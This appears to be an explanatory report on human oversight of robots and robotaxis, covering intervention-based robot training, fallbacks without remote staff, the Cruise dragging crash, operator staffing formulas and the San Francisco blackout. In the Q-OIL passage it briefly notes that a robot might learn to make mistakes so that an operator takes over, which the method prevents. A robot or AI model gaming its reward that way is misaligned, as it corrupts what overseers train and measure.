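In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two people with separate jobs looked after 12 robots. The teleoperator stays at a workstation and takes control of robots through a virtual-reality headset. Zhai and colleagues write that this skill can take weeks or months to learn, so the teleoperator does nothing else. The floor operator walks among the robots, watches for trouble and resets the scene after each attempt. When the floor operator sees that a robot is about to fail, they press a key on a portable keyboard, which stops the robot and calls the teleoperator. A prediction model can also trigger a takeover request.

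The floor operator sees all the robots, learns where they tend to fail, and can then recreate those situations so that the teleoperator records more of the corrections the robots need. After each attempt, a second model, VLAC-CUT, divides the robot's own work into segments. It keeps those in which the robot made progress or recovered from an error, and discards idle periods and the movements that led to failure.

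The team tested the arrangement on four laboratory tasks: putting a beaker in a refrigerator, loading a plate into a measuring instrument called a microplate reader, moving test tubes between racks, and setting a beaker on a magnetic stirrer. For comparison, they trained from the same starting point in each round with the operators' corrections but without the robots' own recordings.

| Task | Success at the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | Last round, without the robots' own recordings | Successes per hour, start to finish |
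|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator | 20% | 45% | 80% | 60% | 10 to 42 |
| Microplate reader | 30% | 45% | 90% | 60% | 13 to 42 |
| Test tubes | 35% | 55% | 95% | 70% | 14 to 37 |
| Stirrer | 55% | 90% | No second round | 70% | 66 to 112 |

The robots became more reliable before they became faster. The average time for the refrigerator task rose from 72 to 85 seconds after the first round, because the robot had learned to recover from its mistakes but still made them. It fell to 67 seconds after the second round. The microplate and test-tube tasks also slowed down and then sped up.

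The hourly figures match the success rate multiplied by 3,600 and divided by the average time per attempt. They therefore leave out the time the floor operator spends resetting the scene, and a factory whose robots stopped after every failure would have lower output. All the success rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 trials for each, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

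The comparison shows the value of adding the robots' own recordings, but it does not test the division of work, because the same two-person arrangement produced both sets of data. Two people who each did both jobs might have managed just as well, though they would have walked more and both would have needed the teleoperator's training.

### How good the corrections are

All these methods rely on operators to do something useful when they take over. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight people who already knew how to operate robots remotely and who supervised a simulated arm on three tasks. The researchers trained a separate control program to a high standard on each task and used it to estimate how much each movement improved the arm's chance of finishing quickly.

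By this measure, only 51.8 to 69.9% of the operator's movements were better than the ones the robot would have made. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from completing the task than when the operator took control. After a typical corrective movement, even the well-trained program would have needed about three times as many steps to finish as after the best available movement. After a typical movement from an ordinary demonstration, it would have needed about twice as many.

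Operators also tended to step in only when the robot had stopped making progress, rather than after a single poor movement. They then had to start from an awkward position, which may be one reason their corrections were worse than demonstrations.

These figures may understate how much the operators helped. About 70% of takeovers did not set the robot back, and one poor movement can be part of a successful rescue. The well-trained program may also have scored good alternatives too low. For example, if an object can be gripped on either side, a program that has learned to use the left may give a low score to an operator who goes for the right. The participants also used a simplified controller that could not rotate the gripper, so people with better equipment might do better.

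Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore treat a correction as a hint about what to try. Their method rewards the robot for exploring movements like the operator's, but lets it drop them if they don't help complete the task. It also keeps the reward from spreading to the moments before the takeover, because the robot might otherwise learn to make mistakes that prompt an operator to take over.

They compared the method with a common alternative that also copies operators' corrections. In the first task, a two-armed robot had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack. It succeeded in 50% of 30 trials when trained with their method and in none when trained with the alternative. Operators were in control for 18% of the training time with the new method and 25% with the alternative. In the second task, pouring coffee beans from a test tube, the success rates were 70% with the new method and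 30% with the alternative, in ten trials each, and operators were in control for 11% and 24% of the training time. Better use of imperfect corrections can therefore reduce the need for help, at least during training.

Nieves gave a commercial example of a correction that a robot should not learn. If a box bursts, an arm might pick up the loose items one by one and put them on the conveyor. Each pick would succeed, but the sorting machine further along can only handle whole parcels. Plus One therefore selects which interventions to use for training.

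### Taking over a humanoid

Humanoids are harder to correct because the operator must control a whole body and two hands with many joints. *ROVE* (2026), a study by researchers at XPENG Robotics and three universities, describes how a person takes over. When a supervisor sees that the robot is about to fail, the control program pauses. A second person, wearing a virtual-reality headset and motion-capture equipment, copies the robot's posture as closely as possible. The supervisor then switches control to that person, while software smooths out any sudden joint movements.

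Even skilled operators often hesitated at first or pulled the robot's hand back. The researchers call this period adaptation and treat it separately from the recovery that follows. When they trained the humanoid to copy the interventions directly, without separating the two periods, it did worse than before on both test tasks, wiping a whiteboard and putting bread in a toaster. It also often hesitated as the operators had.

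Their own method estimates how promising each situation is and favours movements that lead to more promising ones. Over three rounds, the success rate rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard task and from 57% to 87% on the toaster task.

These success rates come from laboratories. An 80% rate means that one attempt in five fails if nobody steps in, but a factory or warehouse manager would also need to know how often operators would intervene during a shift, how long each handover would take, and how many failures would need someone on site. The handover in *ROVE* occupies two people, and the time spent copying the robot's posture counts towards recovery time. A company that promotes a humanoid by the number of parts it has moved should also publish its interventions per hour and average handling time, because a robot could move the same number of parts alone or with frequent help.

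### Improving without corrections

Robots can also improve without further corrections. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a fleet of up to 96 two-armed AgiBot G2 robots that learned from one another's attempts. People marked each attempt as a success or a failure, reset the scene and watched for safety problems, but did not show the robots what to do.

When an attempt failed, the software searched the fleet's successful attempts for moments similar to the last few seconds before the failure, and gave those moments more weight in training. A robot that had failed to fit a charger into a box could learn from another that had succeeded from a similar position.

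With all 96 robots contributing, the success rate for packing a phone and its accessories rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, measured over 120 trials on two robots that had not taken part in the training. Human operators controlling the same type of robot remotely succeeded in 75% of their trials. The task takes two to three minutes. If it takes 150 seconds and someone needs 5 minutes to correct each failure, the output formula gives an increase from about 17 to 23 boxes an hour.

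In a test with 16 robots, the success rate was 86.7% with the search for similar moments. Without it, the rate fell to 64.2%, which was lower than at the start. With only eight robots, the success rates for packing phones and assembling a stool also fell below their starting levels, perhaps because the fleet had too few successful attempts to learn from.

Before the robots started learning from one another, operators had already demonstrated the tasks and corrected the robots' mistakes, so the study does not show that companies can do without corrections from the beginning. The corrections raised the average success rate over five tasks from 36.3% to 81.0%, and the fleet's own experience then raised it to 97.3%. A robot that succeeds only about a third of the time gives the others few good examples. Corrections may therefore be most valuable early on, while later the fleet can supply most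 of its own training data.

Even without giving corrections, people had to judge and reset every attempt. During one day's run with 96 robots, a fault affected some part of the fleet every 22 minutes on average. Most of the robots kept working through each fault, so downtime was only 1.3% of total robot time. On a production line, the next box arrives without a person resetting the scene, but someone still has to clear up after a failure.

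A warehouse also changes more than these experiments did. Nieves predicted that a warehouse whose robots had learned every product could run without human help for "about two days" before new packaging caused trouble. His company sells human help, but his point about packaging is plausible. Suppose 1% of parcels come in unfamiliar packaging, and the robot needs help with half of those and 0.5% of the rest. It would then need help with about 1% of all parcels. Training on familiar parcels could at best halve that rate, and the other half would remain as long as new packaging kept arriving. Retraining the robots every week instead of every month could reduce that half too, because each new design would be unfamiliar for a shorter time.

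## Operating with no person on call

Even the fleet of 96 robots that learned from one another's attempts needed people to reset scenes and deal with faults. When no operator is on call, a robot's own hardware and software do part of that work. For the rest, the company has to keep the robot out of situations it cannot handle or send someone to collect it when it fails.

### What replaces the operator

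The robot first has to detect its own faults. Its computers can check whether each sensor is still sending data, whether the brakes respond and whether two sensors agree. The robot then needs enough working equipment to stop safely, so designers may add a second computer, power supply or braking circuit that does not depend on the first. A backup helps little if one event can disable both it and the original, as when mud covers two cameras mounted side by side.

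Limits on where and when the robot works reduce the number of situations it has to handle. The robot must also detect when it is about to go outside those limits. If it cannot drive in snow and snow begins halfway through a trip, it needs a way to end the trip early.

The right fallback depends on what still works. Cruise (2024), whose robotaxi business General Motors (GM) has since ended, sorted its cars' failures into five levels:

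| Level | What has failed | What the car can still do | What staff do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Something harmless that needs a service | Work until the end of the shift | Service it |
| 2 | Part of a safety system, with enough left to drive | Finish the trip, under tighter limits if necessary, and return to the depot | Repair it at the depot |
| 3 | Something that puts its ability to drive at risk | Pull over at the side of the road | Fetch it |
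| 4 | Part of the main driving system | Slow gradually and steer clear of places such as junctions, using a backup system | Fetch it |
| 5 | All of the main driving system | Stop quickly in its lane | Fetch it |

At the three most serious levels, the car can stop without human help, but someone then has to retrieve it. The scheme also covers only malfunctions, so a car that has misinterpreted the scene may count as fully capable while doing something dangerous.

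### Staying safe and finishing the job

A company that says its robots do not need remote help may mean that they stay safe when nobody answers, or it may be making the much stronger claim that they can finish their work without help.

In the letters to Senator Markey, Interiano made the first claim for Aurora's trucks, and Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox made it for their vehicles. None of the five companies promised that every trip would then reach its destination. When a Motional vehicle loses its connection, the company brings it to a safe state, partly so that staff do not lose track of the fleet. A network failure can therefore end a trip even when the vehicle could have kept driving.

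If 1,000 robotaxis each drive 20 hours a day and meet a problem they cannot solve once every 100 hours, 200 vehicles will be stranded each day. If a crew takes 45 minutes to reach and clear each one, the fleet loses 150 of its 20,000 daily driving hours, or less than 1%. The company might accept that loss, but some of the stranded vehicles would be blocking traffic. Remote assistants who resolved each problem in 30 seconds would cut the lost time to under two hours a day. On public roads, delays to other people may therefore be a stronger reason to keep someone on call than the company's lost output.

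### Warehouses and mines

A company can meet both claims more easily on a private site, where it can mark the floor, repair the road, ban visitors and change the layout to suit the robots. A vehicle that stops in a warehouse aisle may hold up other vehicles, but it does not block an ambulance, and a worker may be only a minute away.

Warehouse vehicles are also slow. One travelling at 2 metres per second (4.5 mph) and braking at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop, plus 0.4 metres if its controls take 0.2 seconds to react. If its laser scanner detects a person 5 metres ahead, it can therefore stop well before reaching them. In areas where vehicles carry whole shelves, companies can keep people out entirely while the vehicles move.

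Mine haul trucks need a different approach because a loaded truck can weigh several hundred tonnes. At 50 km/h (31 mph), it would take 62 metres to stop, assuming a one-second delay and braking at 2 metres per second squared. Seeing a person and braking is therefore a poor main defence, especially on a bend or over a crest, so mines rely heavily on controlling access. They can close the trucks' roads to ordinary traffic and fit every other vehicle that enters with equipment that reports its position, which lets the control system keep vehicles apart before they come into view of each other.

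This protection depends on people keeping the system's information correct. If a digger moves or a crew builds a new junction, someone has to update the map, and a vehicle without working position equipment must stay out. Mines also need control-room staff to assign work and respond to alarms, and crews to clear rocks and recover trucks. A mine can have driverless trucks without being fully autonomous. If a truck stops at a rock and waits for a controller to authorise a way round it, the mine is using exception handling.

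### Protective stops

On sites where people and robots share space, the usual safeguard is a protective stop. The robot stops automatically when a sensor detects someone too close, and it can resume once they have left. An emergency stop is normally a button that a person presses, and someone has to reset it. International standards for these machines include ISO 10218 for industrial robots, ISO 3691-4 for driverless industrial trucks, and ISO 17757 for autonomous mining and earth-moving machines.

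How close is too close depends on how fast both the person and the robot are moving. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, use a formula based on ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work near people:

***S* = *v*ₕ(*t*ᵣ + *t*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*t*ᵣ + *b* + *C* + *z*ᵣ + *z*ₛ**

*S* is the distance at which the robot must begin to stop. The first term is how far the person walks, at speed *v*ₕ, while the system reacts (*t*ᵣ) and the robot stops (*t*ₛ). The second is how far the robot moves, at speed *v*ᵣ, before it starts braking, and *b* is its braking distance. *C* is a safety margin, and the last two terms allow for errors in the measured positions of the robot and the person.

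For example, a person might walk at 1.6 metres per second towards an arm moving at 0.5 metres per second. If the system reacts in 0.1 seconds, the arm takes another 0.3 seconds to stop, and the margin and errors add 15 centimetres, the required separation *S* is about 92 centimetres. The person's movement accounts for 64 centimetres of that. Halving the arm's speed, and with it the stopping time, reduces *S* to about 59 centimetres. A robot that slows down as someone approaches can therefore keep working with that person nearer.

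### Five hours on a motor production line

Kim and colleagues at the South Korean robot maker Neuromeka tested this kind of arrangement on a working production line at the company's factory in Pohang. Two robot arms picked up electric motors, pushed three flexible cables into holes in each motor's circuit board and soldered them. The gap between cable and hole was only 0.3 to 0.6 millimetres. The team used conventional programming for the predictable movements and trained software to handle the rest, with less than 20 minutes of recorded data for each task.

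The robot made 108 motors in 5 hours 10 minutes. It averaged 159 seconds per motor, compared with 141 for experienced workers, but the robot's figure excludes slowdowns and pauses for people nearby. Over the whole run, it averaged 172 seconds. The workers' figure excludes the 10-minute break that factory staff take after every 50 minutes of work.

| | Seconds per motor | Motors per hour |
|---|---|---|
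| Worker, without breaks | 141 | 25.5 |
| Worker, with breaks | 169 | 21.3 |
| Robot, without pauses for people | 159 | 22.6 |
| Robot, averaged over the run | 172 | 20.9 |

The robot was therefore about as productive as a worker at this job, and slightly slower once both sets of interruptions are included. Its main benefit was freeing the worker for other tasks. Previously, one person ran a dipping machine, soldered the cables and tested the motors in turn, taking 319 seconds per motor. Kim and colleagues estimate that this stage would take 160 to 176 seconds with the robot soldering in parallel. They expect the factory's total output to rise by only about 5%, because this stage is a small part of the whole process.

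A laser scanner monitored the space around the robot, which had no fence. The arms slowed to 70% of normal speed when someone came near the table and stopped when anyone reached into the working area. By replaying data from ten motors, the team estimated that these slowdowns and stops added 9% to production time, compared with 23% for a simpler system that stopped whenever it detected anything within 20 centimetres of the table. The scanner system is a research prototype without safety certification. At the reduced speed, the arms' energy stayed below the limits the team used for a blow to the hand or chest, but was nearly three times the limit for the face. The team considered a blow to the face unlikely because the arms work below head height, and calculated that slowing to 43% of normal speed would meet the face limit too.

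Of 324 cable connections, 322 (99.4%) succeeded. The paper's abstract describes this as a pass rate for finished products, but it is the rate for individual connections, and each motor has three. If the two failures were on different motors, 106 of the 108 motors (98%) had every cable connected correctly on the first attempt. With so few failures, the data are compatible with a long-run failure rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 2.2% of connections.

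In both failures, a cable sprang into its hole and vibrated, and the software registered a completed insertion just before the cable settled partway out. The robot kept working, and a worker found the faults during routine testing and repaired each in about 47 seconds. The robot also stopped three times for reasons not counted in the figure of 5 hours 10 minutes, once because solder jammed in the feeder and twice because a worker forgot to load cables.

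The robot needed five unplanned human actions, or about one an hour, besides loading and unloading every 12 to 15 minutes. Nobody had to watch it, but it could not have run for long in an empty building. The team later added software to detect such problems. In tests, the software caught every feeder error but only 78% of soldering failures, so workers still need to inspect the motors.

### When the fallback causes the harm

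Stopping works well for a robot arm over a table because a still arm is usually harmless. But a car that stops on a railway crossing is in more danger than one that keeps going, and a haul truck that stops just over a crest may be hard for the next driver to see. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that a minimal risk condition, despite its name, need not have the lowest possible risk. Moving to a better stopping place can also be dangerous. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her while trying to pull over.

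That evening, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the empty robotaxi. It struck her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with one wheel and stopped with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

Cruise commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent found that the second movement happened because the software misidentified where the car had hit her. Just before impact, the laser sensors used to locate the collision could detect only her raised leg, and the software recorded a side impact instead of a frontal one. The car therefore tried to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in that lane, but an error in its map ruled out stopping there.

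The car's fault detection eventually stopped it. The pedestrian's body held back a wheel, and the software registered the mismatch in wheel speeds as a fault. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. But Exponent found no hardware or software fault that had contributed to the crash, so the car had no earlier fault to detect. One of the car's side cameras had her legs in view throughout. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

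Cruise had remote staff on duty who connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for them. He suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the road quickly. He also argues that Cruise removed its safety monitors too soon, because a person aboard could have been expected to prevent the dragging.

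With nobody on call, a car that waited would have to stay where it was until someone reached it. Emergency crews arrived about eight minutes after this crash, and Cruise's field staff arrived within 10 to 15 minutes. Blocking a lane for that long after every suspected collision with a person would cause delays, most of them unnecessary, but the alternative is to rely on the car's software to decide what to do just after its sensors may have failed to show what it hit. The crews also used the car's communication link to ask remote staff to keep it still while they freed the pedestrian. Without remote staff, firefighters would need a reliable way to immobilise the car themselves, and the car would need to call for help automatically. A bystander called the emergency services after this crash, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise's staff had done so.

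The same choice remains in current designs. Waymo told Senator Markey in February 2026 that its vehicles alert staff to confirm a suspected collision, but are designed to pull over whether or not staff confirm it. The company did not explain how a vehicle first checks that nobody is underneath.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. Its first reports to NHTSA had left out the dragging. Cruise later admitted to providing a false record and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office announcement *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. In December 2024, GM said it would stop funding the robotaxi business. ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis* reports that GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the crash was probably not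 the only reason. Claims Journal (2025) reports that GM had invested more than $10 billion in Cruise since 2016, and that half of Cruise's staff lost their jobs when GM absorbed the company in February 2025.

### Public roads

None of the seven companies that answered Senator Markey runs a public-road service without remote staff. Aurora's remote staff work in shifts around the clock, and Waymo can transfer work to another centre if one fails. Companies would have little reason to pay for such cover if their vehicles could always finish their trips without it. All seven companies are American, so their answers do not rule out an unstaffed service elsewhere, perhaps a shuttle on a short fixed route.

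Many trips probably finish without human assistance, since Waymo's vehicles resolve most of their requests for help themselves. But a service also has to handle the trips that go wrong, and a company cannot know in advance which those will be. Waymo's injury record does not show that a service can run safely without remote staff, because the company achieved it with remote staff on duty.

Data from periods when vehicles lost contact with their operators would be more direct evidence. A company could publish how many vehicles finished their trips, how many stopped in a traffic lane, and how long each waited for someone to collect it. In their letters, the five companies describe how they designed their vehicles to behave when a connection is lost, but they give no such figures.

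## How many robots one person can oversee

A company that keeps operators on call has to decide how many robots each of them will serve. Robotics researchers first approached this by asking how long an operator can leave a robot alone. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a measure called fan-out, which estimates how many robots one person can operate effectively at once. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, used it in this form:

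**Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1**

Neglect time is how long an operator can expect to ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to bring the robot back to peak performance.

Suppose a delivery robot can work alone for 120 seconds and then needs 40 seconds of attention. After helping one robot, the operator can help three others for 40 seconds each before the first needs attention again. The fan-out is 120 ÷ 40 + 1, or four robots.

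How long a robot can work without attention, called its neglect time, depends heavily on the form of oversight. Crandall and colleagues had 40 students guide simulated robots through mazes while doing other tasks. After 30 seconds without attention, robots following a list of waypoints still worked at about 40% of capacity, while robots that the students steered, or instructed one junction at a time, had almost stopped making progress. Under teleoperation, neglect time is close to zero, so one person can operate little more than one robot.

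A high fan-out does not always mean a good system. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. The operator can then look after more robots, but each one gets less done.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the robots need help one at a time, and that the operator turns to each immediately and knows what to do. In practice, switching to another robot takes time, and that robot's performance may keep falling until the operator understands the situation. If this adds 20 seconds to each interaction in the example, the fan-out drops from four to three.

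Robots also wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added two kinds of waiting to the formula. A robot may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. Their version is:

**Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1**

Adding 20 seconds of waiting to the 60 seconds of interaction gives 2.5 in the example, so the operator can properly manage only two robots.

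Cummings and Mitchell tested the effect of waiting time in a simulation in which one person supervised four military drones. Accounting for it cut the predicted number of drones per person by up to 67%, mostly because operators failed to notice that a drone needed them. The prediction fell by 36% even when a highly automated system left the operator only exceptions to manage. A reliable alert should reduce this kind of waiting, so the figures apply better to continuous supervision, where operators struggle to stay vigilant, than to robots that detect their own problems and alert an operator.

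Each interaction also takes longer as the group grows, because the operator has more robots to remember. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments*, a 2014 paper, describes earlier work by Olsen and Wood in which adding simulated robots beyond about eight brought diminishing returns. The number at which returns diminish depends on the task.

Finally, the formula treats the robots as independent. When Crandall and colleagues had 24 people manage three robots each, their predictions were mostly close, except in complicated mazes, where any robot could collect any target. There, people stationed the robots in different areas and ignored those with no target nearby, and the teams finished much faster than predicted. Robots that share a street can also make each other's work harder.

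### Requests as a queue

For exception handling, it is more useful to treat requests as calls to a call centre. The amount of work they create is:

**Offered work = robots × requests per robot per hour × handling time in hours**

If 100 robots each make three requests an hour and each request takes 40 seconds, they create 12,000 seconds of work an hour, enough to keep 3.33 operators constantly busy. Four operators could do that much work, but many robots would have to wait because requests arrive irregularly.

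Call centres estimate the chance of waiting with the Erlang C formula, which Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applies to remote operators. With *A* for the offered work and *N* for the number of operators, it is:

**Chance of waiting = *W* ÷ (*S* + *W*)**

***W* = (*A*ᴺ ÷ *N*!) × *N* ÷ (*N* − *A*)**

***S* = 1 + *A* + *A*² ÷ 2! + … + *A*ᴺ⁻¹ ÷ (*N* − 1)!**

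*S* covers the cases in which at least one operator is free, and *W* those in which all are busy. With six operators and enough work to keep an average of 3.33 busy, *S* is 24.6 and *W* is 4.3, so about 15% of requests wait. The requests that wait are delayed by an average of 40 ÷ (6 − 3.33), or 15 seconds.

The table applies the same formula to fleets of 100 and 1,000 robots.

| Robots | Operators | Robots per operator | Share of time operators are busy | Requests that wait | Average wait for those requests |
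|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 25 | 83% | 66% | 60 seconds |
| 100 | 5 | 20 | 67% | 33% | 24 seconds |
| 100 | 6 | 17 | 56% | 15% | 15 seconds |
| 1,000 | 40 | 25 | 83% | 19% | 6 seconds |
| 1,000 | 41 | 24 | 81% | 14% | 5 seconds |
| 1,000 | 48 | 21 | 69% | 1% | 3 seconds |

With one operator for every 25 robots, two-thirds of requests have to wait in a fleet of 100 robots, but only a fifth in a fleet of 1,000. Splitting the larger fleet among ten separate teams of six takes 60 operators, while a single pool of 41 gives about the same chance of waiting.

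Larger fleets need fewer operators per robot because random peaks and lulls in requests partly cancel out. The number of robots needing help at any moment typically varies by about the square root of its average. The small fleet has an average of 3.3 robots needing help, plus or minus 1.8, so a normal peak can add more than half to the work. The large fleet has an average of 33, plus or minus 6, so a normal peak adds less than a fifth. This advantage requires that any operator can answer any request. If some requests need a particular language or certificate, the company in effect has several smaller pools of operators.

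Each robot in this fleet needs two minutes of help an hour, so pooling operators cannot raise the ratio above 30 robots per operator. The fleet's fan-out is also 30. At that ratio, operators would have no free time and the queue of robots waiting for help would keep growing.

Operators may need more free time than it takes to keep waits short. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. The operators in the pool of 41 are busier than that. Keeping them below 70% would take 48 operators, and almost no request would then have to wait.

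Robot arms can often work with much smaller teams of operators, since a waiting arm rarely endangers anyone. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) studied single arms learning four tasks with occasional human help. It estimates that one operator shared by ten arms would be busy 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. Under Erlang C, the chance that a request must wait for a single operator equals the share of time that operator is busy, so up to about three in ten requests would wait. The paper did not test a group of arms sharing an operator, and it warns that its averages do not limit how many arms might call at once.

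An earlier experiment, *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019), tested one operator helping four simulated arms in parallel to reach objects on crowded shelves. Twenty scenes could take up to 100 minutes one at a time, but no more than 25 minutes in groups of four. The system waited an average of 15 seconds for the operator, and the arms succeeded slightly less often.

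### When many robots ask at once

Erlang C assumes that requests arrive independently and at a steady average rate. A power cut, flood or faulty software update breaks that assumption by affecting many robots at once.

If 40 of the 100 robots need help at once, on top of their normal requests, the six operators need about ten minutes to clear the backlog. The normal requests leave them spare capacity equal to only 2.67 people.

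A lasting problem is worse. If each moving robot starts requesting help 12 times an hour instead of three, six operators, who can answer at most 540 requests an hour, can keep only 45 robots moving. The other 55 would be standing still at any given time.

In the fleet of 1,000, the 41 operators could keep only about 307 robots moving, so more than two-thirds would be stopped. The larger pool has less spare capacity per robot, so it copes worse with a problem that affects every robot. But if the 1,000 robots were spread evenly over ten cities and only one city lost power, there would be enough work for about 43 operators, slightly more than the 41 could handle. A team of six serving only that city would have enough work for more than 13.

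### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across the city, and streets gridlocked. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the outage caused "a concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation. The requests backed up, and some cars waited at junctions for an answer.

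At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said that the cars had few problems early in the blackout. Requests built up as the outage lasted into the evening. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo's data showed 1,593 stoppages in the affected area, and that just over 800 of its robotaxis entered the area between noon and 11 p.m. Some cars must have stopped more than once. Each stoppage lasted at least two minutes, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026).

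The number of signals alone does not explain the backlog. Even if all 7,000 crossings had needed a 40-second answer, answering them would have taken 78 hours in total, or 67 minutes for each of the roughly 70 assistants Waymo later said it had on duty. The requests probably came in a short period, took longer than usual to answer, or arrived along with many other requests, for instance from cars stuck in traffic. Waymo has not published how many requests there were or how long they took.

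Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if remote assistance treats each car separately. If staff answered requests in the order they came in, they could end up advising a car at the back of a jam while the one at the front was still waiting.

Emergency services had to wait too. The city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, lists at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car by hand. At least three cars obstructed emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

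Waymo announced that it was suspending service a little after 7 p.m., according to Mission Local (2025), and had cars back on the road on Sunday afternoon. It told the hearing that it had not stopped earlier because its protocol was to finish trips in progress, and that the power company's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, said he had called Waymo's chief executive to ask the company to take its cars off the road (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025).

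Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". That is fair regarding the cars' ability to cross a dark junction. But their software also determined when they asked for help, and Waymo acknowledges that it set up the confirmation checks early in its deployment and was adapting them to its larger fleet. Checks that staff can easily handle for 100 cars can overwhelm them when 800 cars meet the same problem.

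Waymo's main change reduces the number of requests for help. It can now tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut, so cars do not need to ask for help at dark traffic signals. The company also told the city it had trained more hotline staff and created a system for handling the most urgent problems first. Waymo would not say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more staff for emergencies.

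Cummings, who led the drone study, also called for federal regulation of remote operations, with backup staff for catastrophic failures, in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Backup staff would help with unforeseen problems, but a company would need many of them for an outage this large. One message to the fleet can prevent thousands of requests, although a mistake in it could affect every car at once.

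In a simulation in *HECTOR* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), one operator directed 80 robots as a fleet by setting tasks and priorities, and software divided the work among them. The operator doesn't have to instruct each robot separately, but this approach doesn't help an operator decide which way a particular car should go round a fallen tree.

### Two estimates of how many operators fleets need

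*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2020) models staffing for requests that arrive in batches, though of a different kind from those in San Francisco. When one car predicts a difficulty, software simulates many ways the scene could develop and sends each to a different operator, so that the car has an answer ready for whichever one occurs. A single request can therefore briefly occupy hundreds of operators.

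One model assumes that New York taxis each drive 70,000 miles a year and need help once every 5,205 miles. A fleet of 1,000 would average fewer than two requests an hour. If each request created a batch of 500 one-minute tasks, the work would occupy about 13 operators on average. But the fleet would need hundreds of operators to keep the chance of all of them being busy to one in 1,000. It would still need no more operators than taxis, and far fewer if the batches were smaller.

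Larger pools of operators are also more efficient in the model. When Daw and colleagues extended it to all peak-hour traffic in large American cities, New York had three times as much driving as Phoenix but needed only two and a half times as many operators. New York's operators would be busy 87% of the time, compared with 73% for those in Phoenix.

Goodall estimated that 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States. He assumed that every vehicle drove itself and needed five minutes of help once every 397 hours. About 12 million vehicles are on American roads at any moment, so these assumptions would keep roughly 2,500 operators busy on average. His estimate is higher, presumably because it allows for shifts and busy periods.

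Both estimates base the need for help on California's 2018 reports of disengagements, when a test vehicle's automated driving stopped. These reports are a poor guide to remote assistance, because a vehicle that receives advice keeps driving itself. In 2023, Cruise said that its robotaxis had a remote assistance session every four to five miles, more than 1,000 times as often as the one per 5,205 miles that Daw and colleagues had taken from Cruise's 2018 report. Cruise's cars were in these sessions 2 to 4% of the time. If all 12 million vehicles needed help 3% of the time, 360,000 operators would be busy at any moment, and covering every shift would require more.

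The number for a future fleet could be much lower than that, because Cruise's figures describe one company's cars in difficult city traffic three years ago. But 19,072 is a reasonable forecast only if vehicles need help far less often than Cruise's did.

Goodall used his estimate of how many remote operators the whole country would need to show what would happen if a government stopped automated vehicles during an emergency. In Boston alone, 147,000 vehicles might need a remote driver at once, nearly eight times his national estimate.

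### Later mass stoppages

At least three more groups of robotaxis stopped in 2026, though none of the reports lists a backlog of requests like the one in San Francisco as a cause.

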